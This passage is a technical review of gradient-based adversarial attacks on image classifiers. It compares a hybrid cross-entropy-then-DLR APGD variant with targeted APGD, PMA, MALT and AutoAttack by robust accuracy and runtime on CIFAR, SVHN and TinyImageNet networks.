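A single search can still miss many errors that AutoAttack finds. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with MMA, which tries to move the decision boundary away from the training images, accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines targeted attacks with the gradient-free Square Attack, so the difference doesn't show how many of the extra errors required a target.

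### Cross-entropy first, then DLR

An attack can also use more than one loss. MOS-Attack, which Guo, Gong and colleagues presented in 2025, optimizes several losses at once by treating the search as a multi-objective problem. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried a much simpler approach in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, using two familiar losses one after the other.

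APGD computes a gradient at the starting point before it enters its main loop. Variant A of the new attack takes this first gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from untargeted DLR. For a network without random components, this changes only one gradient, but APGD's first step is so long that this gradient determines which corner of the budget the DLR search starts from.

The switch may have a side effect, because Al-Najjar and Jelasity say that the initialization also supplies the starting value of the loss. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR can't be positive until the network makes an error. If APGD kept the cross-entropy value as its best so far, no later point could exceed it before an error, and every halving of the step size would send the search back to the start. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from these returns and not from the first direction,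 a possibility the paper doesn't discuss.

Variant A+ adds a few steps at the beginning of the main loop. Each one maximizes the negative of the targeted DLR loss toward the class with the tenth-highest logit, which pushes the image away from that class. If the true class has a logit of 5, the next three have 2, 1.5 and 0.5, and the tenth has 0, the step lowers the tenth class with a weight of 1 and the true class with a weight of 0.25, and raises the third and fourth classes with a weight of 0.625 each. The extra steps therefore favor the second- and third-best wrong classes and give no weight to the leading one, which may be why they lead to errors that ordinary DLR misses.

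The attack returns to ordinary DLR once the tenth-ranked classes stabilize. It tracks the share of images in a batch whose tenth-ranked class has not changed since the previous step, and switches at the first unusually large rise in that share. It reuses that step number for all later batches. Al-Najjar and Jelasity chose the tenth class without testing other ranks. On CIFAR-10, it is the class with the lowest logit.

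The table gives their results with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, 100 steps per run and no restarts. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | Variant A | Variant A+ | APGD-T | Time, A+ | Time, APGD-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 67.44% | 67.29% | 275 s | 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 73.48% | 71.61% | 71.01% | 70.74% | 70.73% | 1,372 s | 9,897 s |
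| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 38.94% | 38.81% | 215 s | 1,241 s |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.12% | 43.92% | 43.14% | 42.88% | 42.70% | 1,107 s | 6,343 s |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 64.72% | 64.02% | 742 s | 4,965 s |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 31.40% | 31.28% | 648 s | 3,294 s |

All the untargeted attacks take about the same time. On the first network, APGD-CE took 272 seconds and APGD-DLR 276.

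Most of APGD-T's apparent advantage over APGD-CE doesn't depend on targets. On the first network, the gap is 2.99 points. Changing the loss to DLR closes 2.05 points, starting with cross-entropy closes another 0.56, and the steps away from the tenth class close 0.23. That leaves 0.15 points, or 15 images in 10,000. The gap is wider on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the change of loss alone closes about four fifths of it. The largest remainder is 0.70 points, on SVHN.

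The order of the losses matters. Variant B, which starts with DLR and then switches to cross-entropy, left 69.55% robust accuracy on the first network. This made it a stronger attack than APGD-CE but a weaker one than plain APGD-DLR.

### The errors that remain

The remaining gap might only reflect APGD-T's nine attempts. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also tested four networks from RobustBench with five restarts of each untargeted attack, and Variant A+ still finished 0.03 to 0.16 points above APGD-T. That is about the same gap as on most of the other networks, though these were different networks. Five untargeted runs also took more than half as long as APGD-T, which removed much of the speed advantage.

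Each attack found some errors that the other missed. On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, 67.25% of images survived both, so APGD-T broke 19 images that Variant A+ missed, and Variant A+ broke 4 that APGD-T missed. On the larger network, the corresponding counts were 9 and 8. A second run of either attack would probably also have found a few new errors.

Running the fast attack first saves time only if the evaluator leaves out APGD-T. On the smaller network, the two together took 2,080 seconds, longer than APGD-T alone. Variant A+ spends 100 steps on every image it fails to break, and APGD-T would probably have broken the images it removes on an early target. Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing APGD-DLR with their variants in AutoAttack, but the standard version has had no untargeted DLR since August 2020. The suggestion applies to AutoAttack+, to the version for networks with random components,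 and to papers that use only AutoAttack's untargeted parts.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't compare their attack with PMA, but both papers tested the same four networks from Wang and colleagues. Melamed and colleagues used MALT to attack the two CIFAR-100 networks among them.

| Network | Variant A+ | PMA | APGD-T | AutoAttack | MALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 67.44% | 67.33% | 67.29% | 67.31% | |
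| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 70.74% | 70.67% | 70.73% | 70.70% | |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 38.94% | 38.92% | 38.81% | 38.79% | 38.79% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 42.88% | 42.83% | 42.70% | 42.68% | 42.66% |

The AutoAttack figures come from Xie and colleagues. Both papers ran APGD-CE and APGD-DLR on all four networks, and their results for the same attack on the same network differed by 1 to 9 images in 10,000. This variation can help judge differences this small.

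On the two CIFAR-100 networks, MALT left 2 and 4 fewer images correctly classified than APGD-T with the ordinary logit ranking. These differences are well within the variation between papers, and MALT's figures are the best of five runs, so the comparison gives no evidence that its ranking of targets helped on these networks. Variant A+ and PMA each left 13 to 22 more images correctly classified than MALT. Some of that gap is noise too, but both single searches were weaker than APGD-T on both networks. PMA was slightly stronger than Variant A+ on all four networks, by 2 to 11 images.

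*AttackBench*, by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, compared how well targeted and untargeted APGD find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with both limited to 2,000 passes per image. An attack would score 100 if it always matched the best result from more than 100 attack implementations. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the targeted version scored 97.6 and the untargeted one 97.5 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they scored 99.2 and 97.0, and the targeted version used fewer passes on both datasets. Under the $\ell_1$ norm on CIFAR-10, the untargeted version scored higher, at 90.9 compared with 85.4.

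The choice of implementation made a much larger difference. Untargeted APGD scored 97.0 on ImageNet with a library that uses the DLR loss by default, but 39.1 with the original implementation, run with cross-entropy. Cinà and colleagues note the difference in loss but don't isolate its effect.

The evidence for the hybrid attack is narrower than for PMA. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested only wide residual networks, nearly all adversarially trained. They didn't test full ImageNet, where the probability margin gained the most over DLR, or a defense that hides its gradients. If the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero, Variant A's first step would leave the image unchanged, and the attack would continue as ordinary APGD-DLR.
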